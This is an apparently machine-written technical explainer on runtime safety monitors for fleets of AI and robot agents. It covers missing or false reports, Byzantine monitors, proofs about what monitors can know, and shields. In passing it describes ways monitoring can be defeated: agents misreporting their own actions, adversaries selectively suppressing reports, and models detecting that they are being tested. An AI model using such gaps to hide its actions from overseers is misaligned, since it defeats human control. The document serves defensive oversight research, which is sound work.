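# Runtime safety monitors for fleets of AI agents when central coordination breaks down

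## What a fleet monitor does and how it can lose its centre

A runtime monitor is a program or a person that checks a running system against a rule, and reports or intervenes when the system breaks it. A watchdog timer, which restarts a device that has stopped responding, is an old and simple example. The research field, runtime verification, took its name from a 2001 workshop and falls between software testing and mathematical proof. A fleet is a group of agents (robots, vehicles or software agents) working at once under one operator or one set of rules, and many operators monitor their fleet from one central point. That point can lose contact with the agents, get data on only some of what they do, receive false reports, or fall behind. What the monitors can still guarantee then depends on where they are located, what information they receive and what they can stop.

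### What a monitor observes, decides and does

Engineers add code to the system that records each relevant event, such as a purchase or a vehicle's entry into a restricted zone. The monitor compares these records with its rule and returns a verdict of violated, not violated or unknown. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that returns "unknown" whenever it has found no violation but cannot account for all the evidence. This is meant to prevent a false all-clear, a report of no violation when a violation did happen and the evidence of it was missing. The researchers consider a false all-clear worse than an ordinary missed detection because whoever reads the verdict cannot tell it apart from the verdict on a clean system.

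*A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) contrasts offline monitoring, which inspects a recorded log after the fact, with online monitoring, which runs alongside the system and slows it somewhat. Only an online monitor can change the outcome of the run it watches, though it may act too late. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) separates passive checking from adaptation, which limits the damage after a violation, and from enforcement, which prevents the violation.

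Where engineers attach a monitor determines whether it can enforce rules. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes points in an AI agent's software that only report an activity from points that hold an operation until the monitors respond. At a reporting point, a monitor can log the event and warn someone. At a holding point, it can also block the operation or replace it with another, and the design leaves room for pausing, asking a human for approval and aborting the task. A warning issued after a payment has gone out may still be useful, but it cannot stop the payment.

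A rule for a holding point can be very short. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing such rules for agents whose actions are chosen by a language model. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The attempted transfer is the trigger, and the check is whether Bob is a verified family member. If he is not, the agent must ask the user before continuing. Other enforcements make the model re-examine its plan, run a preset action or stop. In tests on agents that write and run code, the rules prevented unsafe executions in more than 90% of cases, with delays of milliseconds. These are good results for rules about one agent, but they don't show what happens when a rule concerns several agents at once.

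### How monitoring differs from testing

Developers can also check an agent before it acts. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists model checking (a search through the states a plan could reach), static analysis of an agent's code, and theorem proving. It also lists runtime monitoring, as a way to enforce what those methods verify. Pre-release checks can cover many possible runs before any of them causes harm. A monitor covers only the run in progress, but it checks the real system in its real surroundings.

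That second quality matters a lot for AI agents. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, that a model may behave differently when given the same input twice, and that some models can detect that they are being tested. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research priorities and emerging practice, points out that agents also carry memory from one session to the next and take in outside content, so an agent may stop behaving as it did when its developers approved it. It also advises deployers to test how agents behave together, even when evaluators have judged each of them safe alone.

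### Four purchasing agents and three ways to watch them

Suppose agents A, B, C and D buy supplies for one company. Each may spend up to 300 a day, and together they may spend up to 1,000. One day they spend 300, 300, 250 and 200. Each agent has stayed within its own limit, but their total of 1,050 exceeds the shared limit.

The limit of 1,000 is a fleet-wide rule, one that only the agents' joint behaviour can break. Robot fleets have such rules too. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a surveillance swarm with a cap on its combined radio emissions, which the swarm can exceed even while every vehicle stays under its own cap.

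**Local monitoring** gives each agent its own monitor, which checks only that agent or that agent and its neighbours. A monitor that checks only its own agent doesn't need the network, so it keeps working when every link is down. In the example, each of the four local monitors checks a purchase against 300 and approves it. All four are working correctly, but they miss the breach because none of them has the information that would reveal it.

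**Central monitoring** sends reports from the whole fleet to one monitor, which checks them together. After the purchases by A, B and C, the monitor has counted 850. When D asks to spend 200, only 150 remains, so the monitor refuses. The monitor can warn about an overspend only if each report arrives in reasonable time, but preventing one is much more demanding because a request and an answer must cross the network before every purchase.

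Prevention also depends on how the monitor handles requests. Ferrando proves that a gate keeps a system within its rule if every effect passes through the gate, the gate handles requests one at a time, it rejects every unsafe request, and the operation stops if the gate rejects it or fails. The one-at-a-time condition is easy to break in a fleet. If C and D send requests at the same moment, when the total stands at 600, a monitor may compare 850 with the limit for C and 800 for D, approve both, and end at 1,050, which is over the limit. A monitor can also be too strict. If it treats D's refused attempt as a permanent violation, it will then refuse a purchase of 150 that would have been within the limit. Ferrando therefore records attempts separately from completed effects.

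Even a working centre cannot see its whole fleet at a single instant, because reports from different agents describe different moments. If agent A cancels an order for 100 and agent B then places the same order, a monitor that read A's total before the cancellation and B's total after the new order counts the 100 twice and reports a sum that the fleet never reached.

**Layered monitoring** puts group coordinators between the local monitors and a fleet-wide monitor. Suppose A and B report to one coordinator, and C and D to another. The coordinators forward subtotals of 600 and 450, and the fleet-wide monitor adds them to get 1,050. In the layered design of Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, a coordinator decides any rule that concerns only its own group and passes the rest up with a statement of how complete its evidence is. A coordinator that loses the layer above can therefore still enforce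 its group's rules, but not the 1,000 limit. If a coordinator itself fails, the fleet-wide monitor loses data on a whole group instead of one agent.

Replacing a central monitor with several separate ones removes a single point of failure, but the monitors still need the network to share spending totals. Aceto and Achilleos (2024), in *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties*, study rules about sets of executions and show how to replace a central monitor with an equivalent set of monitors, one per execution. These monitors reach their joint verdict by sending each other what they have observed. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) describes the general case of systems with no central observation point, where each monitor has a partial view and the design must allow the monitors to communicate and agree.

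### Four breakdowns

**Lost communication** means that reports or commands arrive late or not at all because a link has failed or someone is jamming it. The central monitor cannot tell an idle agent from one whose reports have been lost. In the spending example, losing any one agent's report hides the breach, because the other three add up to at most 850. A monitor that counts a missing report as zero would wrongly conclude that the fleet is within its limit. If D's report is missing, and assuming its local monitor still holds it to 300, the total lies between 850 and 1,150, so the correct verdict is "unknown".

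**Partial observability** means that the links work and the agents are honest, but the monitor cannot see something the rule depends on. Ferrando tested this with a rule that an agent may send a report about an incident only after approval for that same incident. The tests contained six unsafe requests and two safe ones. With a full view, the monitors made no mistakes. Removing the labels that tied approvals to incidents let one unsafe report through. When the monitor could see the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both safe requests. These are constructed cases and give no error rate for real deployments, but they show that a gap in the view can cause either kind of error. Real gaps are often organisational. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report told Rao and colleagues that they did not know which AI systems staff were using on personal devices. For the purchasing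 agents, the equivalent would be a supplier account that nobody had connected to the monitor.

**Uncooperative agents** do not report, do not obey or report falsely, whether by fault or by design. The extreme case is a Byzantine fault, in which a component may do anything, including telling different parties different things. If D spends 200 and reports 100, the centre receives all four reports on time but adds them to 950 and reaches the wrong verdict. The main results in both swarm monitoring papers by Kekatos and colleagues assume that agents may fall silent but do not falsify what they report. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues add that exposing an agent that under-reports requires an independent witness, which in this example could be the supplier's invoice. Singapore AISI similarly concludes that monitoring should run independently of the agent's own reporting, and that the means of stopping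 an agent should be outside the agent's control.

**An overloaded centre** answers too late, even though it is reachable and may have all the evidence it needs. In Ferrando's software, each monitor has a deadline, and an answer that comes after the decision cannot change it. People are often the bottleneck. Rao and colleagues cite an expert's warning that human monitors may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems at scale, but the expert argues this without measuring when they fall behind. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco are an example of overload. Overload seems likely to happen at bad moments, since a disturbance that leaves one agent needing help will often do the same to many others.

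Operators may find it hard to tell which breakdown they have. Silence from D could mean that D is idle, its link is down, it is refusing to report, or its report is waiting in a queue. The remedies differ widely. A backup radio link helps with a failed connection but not with a false report, and extra staff at the centre cannot judge purchases that never reach them.

### Failing open and failing closed

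When an agent needs a verdict and none arrives, the system fails open if it lets the action through and fails closed if it blocks it. This choice exists only if the monitor holds actions before they take effect, because a monitor that only observes always fails open in practice, whatever its settings.

Suppose the purchasing agents lose the centre after A and B have spent 300 each. If the system fails open, C and D go ahead and the fleet overspends by 50. The overspend could have been larger, but the local limits cap the day's total at 1,200. If the system fails closed, C and D buy nothing and 400 of legitimate budget goes unused. The missed purchases are only a nuisance if they were for office chairs, but could do far more harm than an overspend of 50 if they were for a hospital's medicines.

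The problem is harder with physical agents, because blocking an action has consequences of its own. A warehouse robot can usually stand still, but a car that halts in a traffic lane may obstruct an ambulance, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. An attacker who can cut the link could also disable the fleet-wide rule if the system fails open, or the fleet itself if it fails closed. Neither setting is safe in every case, so a sensible operator would probably choose between them for each action, according to whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal does more damage and which is easier to undo.

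Evidence on how monitors cope with these breakdowns comes from proofs, tests, experiments and operating records. Proofs establish what any monitor can or cannot do under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Tests of fallback designs and experiments with robots and language-model agents show how particular systems respond to faults that researchers chose. Records from aviation, robotaxis and cloud computing show unplanned failures at full scale, but seldom allow a comparison with what another design would have done.

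## Proofs about what a monitor can know when reports are missing or false

If a proof shows that no possible monitor can do a certain job under certain conditions, a better program won't help, and the operator has to change the conditions or accept a monitor that does less. Two papers from 2026 prove limits of this kind for fleets whose reports go missing and for fleets whose monitors are faulty.

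### Why no monitor is always right, definite and on time

In a November 2026 paper on incomplete evidence, Kekatos and colleagues study agents that report to a central monitor over an unreliable network. An adversary may delay, reorder or drop any message, or cut an agent off indefinitely, but cannot forge or alter a report. The monitor must give a verdict at regular deadlines. It is *sound* if it never gives a false all-clear and never reports a violation that did not happen. It is *decisive* if it never answers "unknown", and *available* if it always answers by the deadline. They prove that no monitor can have all three properties if establishing a violation takes evidence from two or more agents.

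The theorem concerns rules for which a finite set of events proves a violation and no later event can undo that proof. Such rules include a cap on a fleet's combined total, a limit on how many agents may do something within a given period, and a forbidden sequence of steps spread over several agents. The purchasing agents' shared limit of 1,000 is such a rule if purchases only add to the total. If refunds counted, a later refund could bring the total back under the limit, and the theorem's proof would not apply directly.

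The proof compares two situations, here two days of spending by the purchasing agents. On both Monday and Tuesday, A, B and C spend 300, 300 and 250, and the centre receives all three reports, for a total of 850. On Monday D also spends 200, but its report never arrives. The fleet has spent 1,050, so the correct verdict is "violated". On Tuesday D buys nothing, so the correct verdict is "not violated". At the deadline, the centre has the same three reports on both days, and a program given the same input gives the same verdict. "Not violated" would be a false all-clear on Monday, and "violated" would be a false alarm on Tuesday. The only other options are to answer "unknown" or not to answer.

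Asking D directly does not solve this problem, because D's reply may also miss the deadline. Choosing the report at random does not solve it either, because a monitor that reports a violation with probability *p* is wrong with probability *p* on Tuesday and 1 − *p* on Monday, so it is wrong at least half the time on at least one of the two days.

The theorem still allows the centre to clear the fleet in some cases when a report is missing. If A, B and C had together spent only 650, and D's local monitor could be relied on to hold D to 300, the total could not exceed 950, so the centre could clear the fleet without D's report. But an adversary who wants to hide an overspend will choose a day when the centre cannot rule one out without the missing report.

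### Conditions that avoid the limit

Kekatos and colleagues identify three assumptions on which the theorem depends. The first is that proving a violation requires records from more than one agent. If one agent's own records are enough, its local monitor can decide alone, as it does with the individual limit of 300.

Another assumption is that messages can take any length of time. If every report were certain to arrive within five seconds, a centre that had heard nothing from D five seconds after closing time could conclude that D bought nothing. However, the guarantee has to hold even against an attacker, so a radio link that can be jammed does not provide it.

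The theorem also depends on the deadline. Without one, a monitor can wait for complete evidence before giving a verdict. That would suit a monthly audit, but it's not much use to an agent that needs approval while a supplier is waiting.

Readers who know distributed computing may recall two older results. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) showed that when there is no limit on how slow messages can be, any protocol for getting a group of processes to agree on a yes-or-no value might never finish, even if only one process is faulty. This result is known as FLP. Under the CAP theorem, machines that share data must either leave some requests unanswered or risk giving out-of-date answers when the network between them splits.

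Kekatos and colleagues explain that the new theorem follows from neither FLP nor CAP. FLP is about several parties reaching agreement, whereas here one monitor decides alone and lacks the evidence. The conflict here is between soundness and decisiveness, and the deadline forces it, much as a network split forces the conflict between consistency and availability in CAP. An operator worried about losing the centre might keep copies of it in several places. This helps if one copy fails, but if D's report reached none of them, they all hold the same 850.

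### Making missing evidence visible

Because a monitor cannot always be sound, punctual and decisive, Kekatos and colleagues give up decisiveness and let the monitor answer "unknown". A monitor that always answered "unknown" would be sound and punctual but useless, so they also require it to reach the correct verdict within a bounded delay whenever no evidence is missing. To do that, it must distinguish complete evidence from incomplete evidence, which requires several mechanisms together.

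**A separate record of completeness.** The monitor tracks what the evidence shows and, separately, how much of the evidence it can account for. The joint verdict is only as complete as the evidence from the worst-covered agent, so a gap in one agent's evidence is enough to turn a fleet-wide all-clear into "unknown". The monitor can still report a violation on incomplete evidence, because the adversary cannot forge reports. If the reports that arrived add up to 1,050, the fleet spent at least that much. The monitor does have to discard duplicates, because a network that delivered A's report twice could otherwise push a legitimate total over the limit. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, handles this by giving every event its own identifier.

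**Numbering by each agent.** D numbers its reports 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the centre has reports 1 and 3 but not 2, then report 2 must exist. This check never raises a false alarm about missing evidence, but it cannot show whether report 2 is lost or just late. It also cannot detect missing reports at the end of the sequence, such as when D's last purchase of the day is number 3 and only reports 1 and 2 arrive.

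**Regular beacons.** To cover the blind spot, each agent sends a short message at fixed intervals with the highest number it has used and the current time. A beacon showing that D had reached number 3 by 17:00 reveals that the last report is missing. If the beacon does not arrive within a set waiting time, the centre marks D's evidence as unavailable. The monitor has to time this wait itself, because anyone who silences D also silences every signal D sends.

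One beacon per agent per period is enough, however many purchases the agent makes. Kekatos and colleagues also prove that no scheme can work with fewer. If D sends nothing during a period in which its purchases could have broken the rule, a sound monitor cannot conclude that the fleet complied during that period. Operators who want to save bandwidth should therefore be careful about treating silence as evidence of compliance.

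The waiting time is a guess about how slow the network can get. In the 1990s Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg developed a theory of *failure detectors*, components that indicate which of a system's processes seem to have crashed, and classified them by the mistakes they make. A detector based on waiting times may wrongly suspect an agent whose beacon is slow, and becomes reliable only once the network's delays stabilise. Even a perfect crash detector would not be enough here, because D may be running normally and buying things while its link to the centre is blocked. The monitor needs to determine whether D has issued any reports that have not arrived.

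**Joins and departures as evidence.** Some rules also depend on who belongs to the fleet. Suppose robots must observe every sector each hour, and the centre has heard nothing from the only robot responsible for the northern sector. The robot may have left service before the hour began without being replaced, which violates the rule. Or it may have observed the sector but lost its link before reporting, in which case the fleet kept the rule. Kekatos and colleagues prove that even perfect detection of which robots are reachable cannot distinguish these cases, because the robot is unreachable in both. To fix this, they have a departing robot send a numbered departure record through the same protected channel as its other reports. If the record arrives, the centre can report the violation instead of answering "unknown".

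Arrivals matter just as much, because a centre can detect missing reports only from agents it expects to hear from. A fifth purchasing agent that nobody had registered could spend 200 without any report appearing to be missing.

**Dated verdicts.** Even with all this in place, the centre could give a false all-clear between the moment D falls silent and the end of the waiting time. Suppose D's last beacon left at 14:00 and the waiting time is ten minutes. At 14:05 every sequence still looks complete, but an all-clear for 14:05 could be false. The monitor therefore dates each verdict to the latest moment for which it has complete evidence from every agent. If it has complete evidence from A, B and C up to 14:04 but from D only up to 14:00, the verdict is "not violated up to 14:00", which remains true whatever D did at 14:01. In normal operation the date lags behind the present by at most one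 beacon period plus the longest transport delay, assuming that the monitor keeps up with processing. Under sustained jamming the date stops advancing.

Kekatos and colleagues prove that, with these mechanisms, the monitor never gives a false all-clear for the period its verdict covers. It also gave none in their tests on a small robot swarm. But if D asks at 14:06 to spend 200, knowing that the fleet was within its limit at 14:00 helps only a little. Someone must still decide how old a verdict may be before the system stops relying on it, and whether the system then fails open or closed. One way to build in such a time limit is a lease, a permission that expires unless renewed.

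### When a coordinator disappears

In layered monitoring, reports can disappear unnoticed if a group coordinator numbers them as they arrive. Suppose a coordinator has received ten reports, numbered them 1 to 10 and forwarded the first six when it is destroyed. Its successor starts a new sequence. The fleet-wide monitor now has an unbroken run from 1 to 6 and another from the successor, with no sign that four reports are missing. It may keep giving false all-clears for the rest of the mission. This is worse than ordinary message loss because the numbering that would have exposed the gap was lost along with the reports.

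If agents number their reports, the monitor can detect missing ones the next time each affected agent gets through. Until then, it can still give a false all-clear, which dating its verdicts prevents. If agents delete their copies as soon as the coordinator confirms receipt, reports lost with the coordinator no longer exist anywhere, and the verdict stays "unknown" permanently. Agents should therefore keep each report until it is confirmed by the fleet-wide monitor or another layer that would survive the coordinator's loss.

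Overload can destroy evidence in a similar way. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric* counts evidence as complete only if the backlog of unprocessed reports has stayed below a set level, so that the system has not discarded any. When storage fills up, Kekatos and colleagues advise openly refusing new reports rather than silently deleting old ones, because refusal keeps the numbering intact.

### Filling gaps with probabilities

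An operator who sees the verdict "unknown" several times a day may start to ignore it, or may shut down a fleet that was doing nothing wrong. The monitor can instead estimate what the missing report probably contained.

*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) illustrates this with a Mars rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is operating on its own, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, an order to go to maximum speed with probability 0.05, an order to stop with probability 0.03, or an order to slow down with probability 0.02. If a message does not arrive, the rover's monitor keeps all four possibilities, weighted by these probabilities. Later messages may rule some of them out, because certain messages make sense only after certain others.

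Even when the protocol rules out all but one possibility for a missing message, the monitor cannot be certain of that one. In another example from Ancona and colleagues, the monitor misses a message that had a 0.7 probability of being one kind and a 0.3 probability of being another. It then receives a message that the protocol allows only after the first kind. Ancona and colleagues keep the probability of the first kind at 0.7 rather than raising it to 1, because the missing message may have been of the other kind, in which case the later message violated the protocol.

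This caution does not fully solve the problem. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022), describes a protocol that permits only one kind of event, *a*. If an agent does something else, *b*, and the monitor misses it, the monitor fills the gap with *a*, because it considers only events the protocol allows. If every later event is an *a*, the monitor never detects the violation.

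The method also has practical limits. Each gap must stand for exactly one event, so the monitor has to know how many events it missed. Each further gap multiplies the possibilities, which can soon become too many to track. The 2022 paper divides the work among several monitors that share which possibilities they have ruled out, but all of them must notice a gap at the same time. The researchers call this requirement a serious limitation.

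Deliberate suppression is a bigger problem. Suppose D buys nothing on 90% of days, the network loses 1% of reports at random, and there are no beacons. Then D made a purchase on only about 1 in 900 of the days when the centre hears nothing from it. If someone suppresses every report of a purchase, that rises to 1 in 10, and nothing the centre receives shows that the odds have changed. Probabilities are reasonable for dealing with random losses and for deciding which gaps to investigate first, but they are a poor basis for an all-clear when someone may be choosing which reports go missing.

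### How many observers each event needs

The cases so far have involved failed links but working monitors. Researchers have often assumed even fewer failures. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) noted that most work on monitoring distributed systems assumed that machines don't crash and that the network doesn't lose, corrupt, duplicate or reorder messages.

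Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, study monitors that can themselves fail. In their model, each monitor sees part of what happened, and the monitors exchange records to reconstruct the whole. They ask how many monitors must see each event directly for every working monitor to end up with the complete record when up to *t* monitors may be faulty.

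If faulty monitors can only crash, *t* + 1 monitors must see each event. Take *t* = 1 and suppose that only one monitor saw D's purchase. If it crashes before passing this on, the others have the same records they would have if D had bought nothing. If two monitors saw the purchase, at least one survives. Each monitor sends its record to all the others, waits until it has records from all but *t* monitors (counting its own), and merges them. It can't wait for more because *t* monitors may have crashed. But since it lacks at most *t* records and *t* + 1 monitors saw each event, the merged record includes every event.

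If up to *t* monitors are faulty and can lie (Byzantine faults), each purchase needs 2*t* + 1 observers. A lying monitor may hide a real purchase or invent one. The others should therefore believe in a purchase they did not see only if at least *t* + 1 monitors report it, because at least one of those must be honest. The other *t* observers are needed because up to *t* may hide a real purchase. With *t* = 1, for example, if one of three observers hides D's purchase, the other two can still confirm it.

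| Faulty monitors (*t*) | Observers per event if monitors may crash | Observers per event if monitors may lie | Matching verdicts needed if monitors may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Two observers per purchase are too few even when only one monitor lies. Suppose that two monitors saw each real purchase, and that monitor 1 reports only a purchase of 100, monitor 2 only one of 150 and monitor 3 only one of 200. If monitor 2 is lying, the purchases of 100 and 200 are real, and monitor 2 saw both, reported neither and invented the 150. But monitor 1 or monitor 3 could equally be the liar, with the other two reports being true. The full proof adds two honest monitors that saw only some other purchase, and they cannot identify the liar either. Waiting longer does not help, because the honest monitors receive the same messages in all three cases.

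An operator who collects verdicts from the monitors faces a similar problem. If up to *t* monitors may lie, *t* matching verdicts could all come from liars, so the operator needs *t* + 1 matching verdicts. For many rules, an all-clear also requires monitors that have rebuilt the complete record, since an event they have not seen could break the rule. But a violation can be apparent from part of the record, as with the spending limit. Kekatos and colleagues found the same asymmetry with missing reports.

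These thresholds are hard for real fleets to meet. If each agent has one local monitor, each purchase has one observer, which is too few even if only one monitor may crash. A central monitor does not add an observer if it learns of purchases only through the local monitors. Records from the supplier and the payment provider could supply further observers. Exchanging records also takes a lot of communication, because every monitor sends its full record to every other. With 1,000 monitors, this requires about a million messages, and Rodríguez and colleagues leave open whether shorter messages would suffice.

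Deployed blockchain oracle networks such as Chainlink report market prices to automated contracts. Several nodes submit prices, and a rotating leader chooses which ones go into the report. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a security analysis which found that a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace. Enough nodes sign the report, but nobody rebuilds the full set of submitted prices, so an auditor cannot tell a faithful selection from a manipulated one.

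### How many verdicts the monitors need

When monitors can crash and messages can be slow, FLP is an obstacle to getting all the monitors to agree on one view of the fleet. Each monitor has to give its own verdict from what it has seen, and someone has to combine the verdicts. One natural method is to declare a breach if any monitor reports one. In *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014) proved that some safety rules can't be monitored correctly with yes-or-no verdicts, however the verdicts are combined.

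Fraigniaud and colleagues use the election of a leader as an example. All participants must name the same leader, and the leader must be one of the participants. Suppose robot 1 names robot 2, and nobody has heard from robot 2 yet. The rule is broken at this point. If robot 2 then appears and names itself, the rule holds. If robot 3 then appears and names itself, the rule is broken permanently. A monitor that has seen only some of the participants needs three possible verdicts: green if everyone it has seen agrees on a leader who is among them, orange if they agree on a leader who has not appeared, and red if they disagree. The election is valid if at least one monitor reports green and none reports red. Fraigniaud and colleagues show that two verdicts are not enough, whatever the monitors compute.

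The number of verdicts needed depends on how often the correct answer can flip as more participants come into view. If it can alternate through a chain of at most *k* situations, *k* + 1 verdicts are always enough. Some rules for *n* monitors need *n* + 1. In *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues extended this to rules about how a system behaves over time. They found that even four verdicts (satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied, presumably violated) are too few for two unreliable monitors that check two pairs of requests and acknowledgements. A dashboard that reduces each local monitor's output to a green or red light may therefore discard information needed for the fleet-wide verdict.

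Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) point out in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* that the positive results assume the monitored system stands still while the monitors work out their verdicts. Few fleets will do this. Without that assumption, they find a harder limit. If a rule depends on the real-time order of events at different processes, such as whether one agent finished before another began, no number of verdicts is enough. If the system timestamps its responses, monitors can check some of these rules, but with a weaker guarantee.

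### What the proofs take on trust

The two 2026 papers make nearly opposite assumptions. Kekatos and colleagues assume that messages can be lost but that the agents and the central monitor are trustworthy. In the model used by Rodríguez and colleagues, monitors can lie, but every message between working monitors eventually arrives, with no deadline. A real fleet may have lossy links, deadlines and lying monitors together. The minimum numbers of observers still apply in that case, because harsher conditions cannot make the task easier, but those numbers may no longer be enough.

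Neither paper's main result protects against an agent that misreports its own actions, as D does when it spends 200 and reports 100. Numbering and beacons don't expose the lie, because no report is missing. Extra monitors don't help if they all read the log that D writes, since three honest monitors will agree on the false figure. Rodríguez and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the monitored system's records are authentic, for example because they are signed or because nobody can alter them afterwards. But D could sign a false record, because a signature only verifies who wrote the record and that it hasn't changed since.

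An independent witness, such as the supplier's invoice, turns this into the easier problem of missing evidence. If the centre expects an invoice and none comes, it can at least answer "unknown". The witness has to be outside D's control, and the centre needs to know that an invoice should exist.

The bound *t* is also an assumption, and perhaps the easiest one to get wrong. Rodríguez and colleagues note that monitors in the same place can fail together, losing events that only they had seen. Suppose each of three monitors fails on 1% of cases. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 0.03% of cases. If they share a weakness and always fail together, the figure is 1%, so the second and third monitors add no protection.

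Copies of one language model seem especially prone to this, since an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. An operator with three such monitors might plan for *t* = 1 but face *t* = 3, which would require seven observers of each event. Adding four more copies would not fix this, because all seven could then fail at once. Monitors built on different models, or a plain program that adds up invoices, would do more to keep *t* small.

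## Proofs about when a central safety rule can be split into local ones

A central monitor that is missing reports cannot always give a definite verdict on a fleet-wide rule. An operator can avoid this by giving each agent its own rule, chosen so that the fleet-wide rule holds whenever every agent follows its own. Each local monitor then has all the evidence it needs. Whether such a split exists, and how much harmless behaviour it forbids, depends mainly on whether the local monitors can exchange messages.

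### Local monitors that exchange messages

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues study rules that compare what several agents do, and they replace the central monitor with local ones that exchange observations. One such rule is non-interference, a security rule under which the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. They prove that the local monitors reach the same verdicts as the central one. Both versions eventually report every violation and raise no false alarms.

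The proof covers rules that meet two conditions. First, as in the theorem on missing reports, any violation must become certain after finitely many events. This excludes "every request eventually gets an answer", because an answer could always still come. Second, the rule must fix at the outset which agents it compares. "Every agent has a partner that always acts as it does" meets this condition, but "whenever one agent acts, some other agent does the same" doesn't, because the other agent may be a different one each time. A central monitor can check that rule, but the local version requires fixing in advance which monitors must message each other. Aceto and colleagues suspect that broadcasting every message to all monitors would remove this restriction, but they haven't proved it.

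The purchasing agents' shared limit meets both conditions if purchase amounts come in fixed steps, because the monitors then have only finitely many running totals to track. Each local monitor reports every purchase to the other three, and all four compute the same total.

The result of Aceto and colleagues relies on strong assumptions about communication. All the agents act in step. After each action, the monitors exchange messages until none has anything left to send, and only then does the next action happen. Every message reaches everyone it is addressed to. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* similarly assumes for its own algorithms that no monitor sends false information, no message is lost, and all components share one count of rounds. An operator using the result of Aceto and colleagues can therefore do without a central monitor but still needs a reliable network.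 Their monitors also only observe, so they would report an overspend after it had happened. The set of agents cannot change during a run.

### Central and factored shields

Preventing a violation requires a shield, a monitor that removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices before it acts. To build one, engineers supply the rule and a model of the surroundings, and the model can be quite coarse. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings may do anything the model allows and the shield picks the agents' actions. The program finds every situation from which the shield can keep to the rule indefinitely, and the finished shield allows only actions that lead to another such situation. It therefore also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable, such as a robot driving towards a wall so fast that it could not brake in time.

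*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea from one learning agent to several. Its central shield checks the combination of actions that the agents propose. If the combination is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

They tested it on four small maps, with two robots learning routes to their targets on each. After 1,000 training episodes, robots using one established learning method still had some collisions on every map without a shield, and none with it. Larger penalties for collisions were a poor substitute for the shield. Under a simpler learning method, high penalties led robots on two of the maps to stop heading for their targets.

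The number of combinations that a central shield must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two robots on these maps. They also designed *factored* shields, each of which covers one region of the map and whichever robots are in it. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides approve, and otherwise stays where it is. In two other tests with four robots each, unshielded learning produced about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes, and factored shields reduced both figures to zero. Waiting at borders can reduce performance. On one of the two-robot maps, the average reward was 74 with a central shield and 38 with factored ones.

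A factored shield is much like a group coordinator in layered monitoring. If one shield fails, the fleet loses protection in only one region, but every robot still has to reach some shield before every move.

### Splitting a shield without messages

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a method that Melcer, Amato and Tripakis published in 2022 for turning a central shield into local ones that never communicate. For each situation, the method starts from one combination of actions known to be safe, then tries adding actions to each agent's permitted set. An addition stays only if every combination the agents could then choose is safe and each agent can still tell from its own observations which state the shield will be in next.

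Suppose two robots are at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each can enter or wait. Both can see whether the bridge is occupied, but neither can tell what the other is about to do.

| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 waits** | safe | safe |
| **Robot 1 enters** | safe | collision |

A central shield can allow all three safe combinations. The method of Melcer and colleagues might start with both robots waiting, then test adding "enter" for robot 1. The possible combinations are now wait–wait and enter–wait, both safe, so the addition stays. Adding "enter" for robot 2 as well would make enter–enter possible, so the method rejects it. Robot 1 may now enter or wait, and robot 2 may only wait. If the method had tested robot 2 first, robot 1 would have to wait instead.

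A cleverer method could not avoid this. If both permitted sets contain "enter", both robots may enter at once, so at least one set must leave it out. The robot with that set yields whenever the two meet in this way, even if the other is not going to cross. The robots could take turns without exchanging messages, with robot 1 allowed to enter in even minutes and robot 2 in odd ones. But their clocks would have to agree, and in any given minute one robot would still have to wait, even if the other was not coming.

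The split can also be much worse than this. Adalat and colleagues point out that if each local shield must be safe against anything the other agent might do, it can permit only waiting, so neither robot ever enters the bridge.

### Quotas for the purchasing agents

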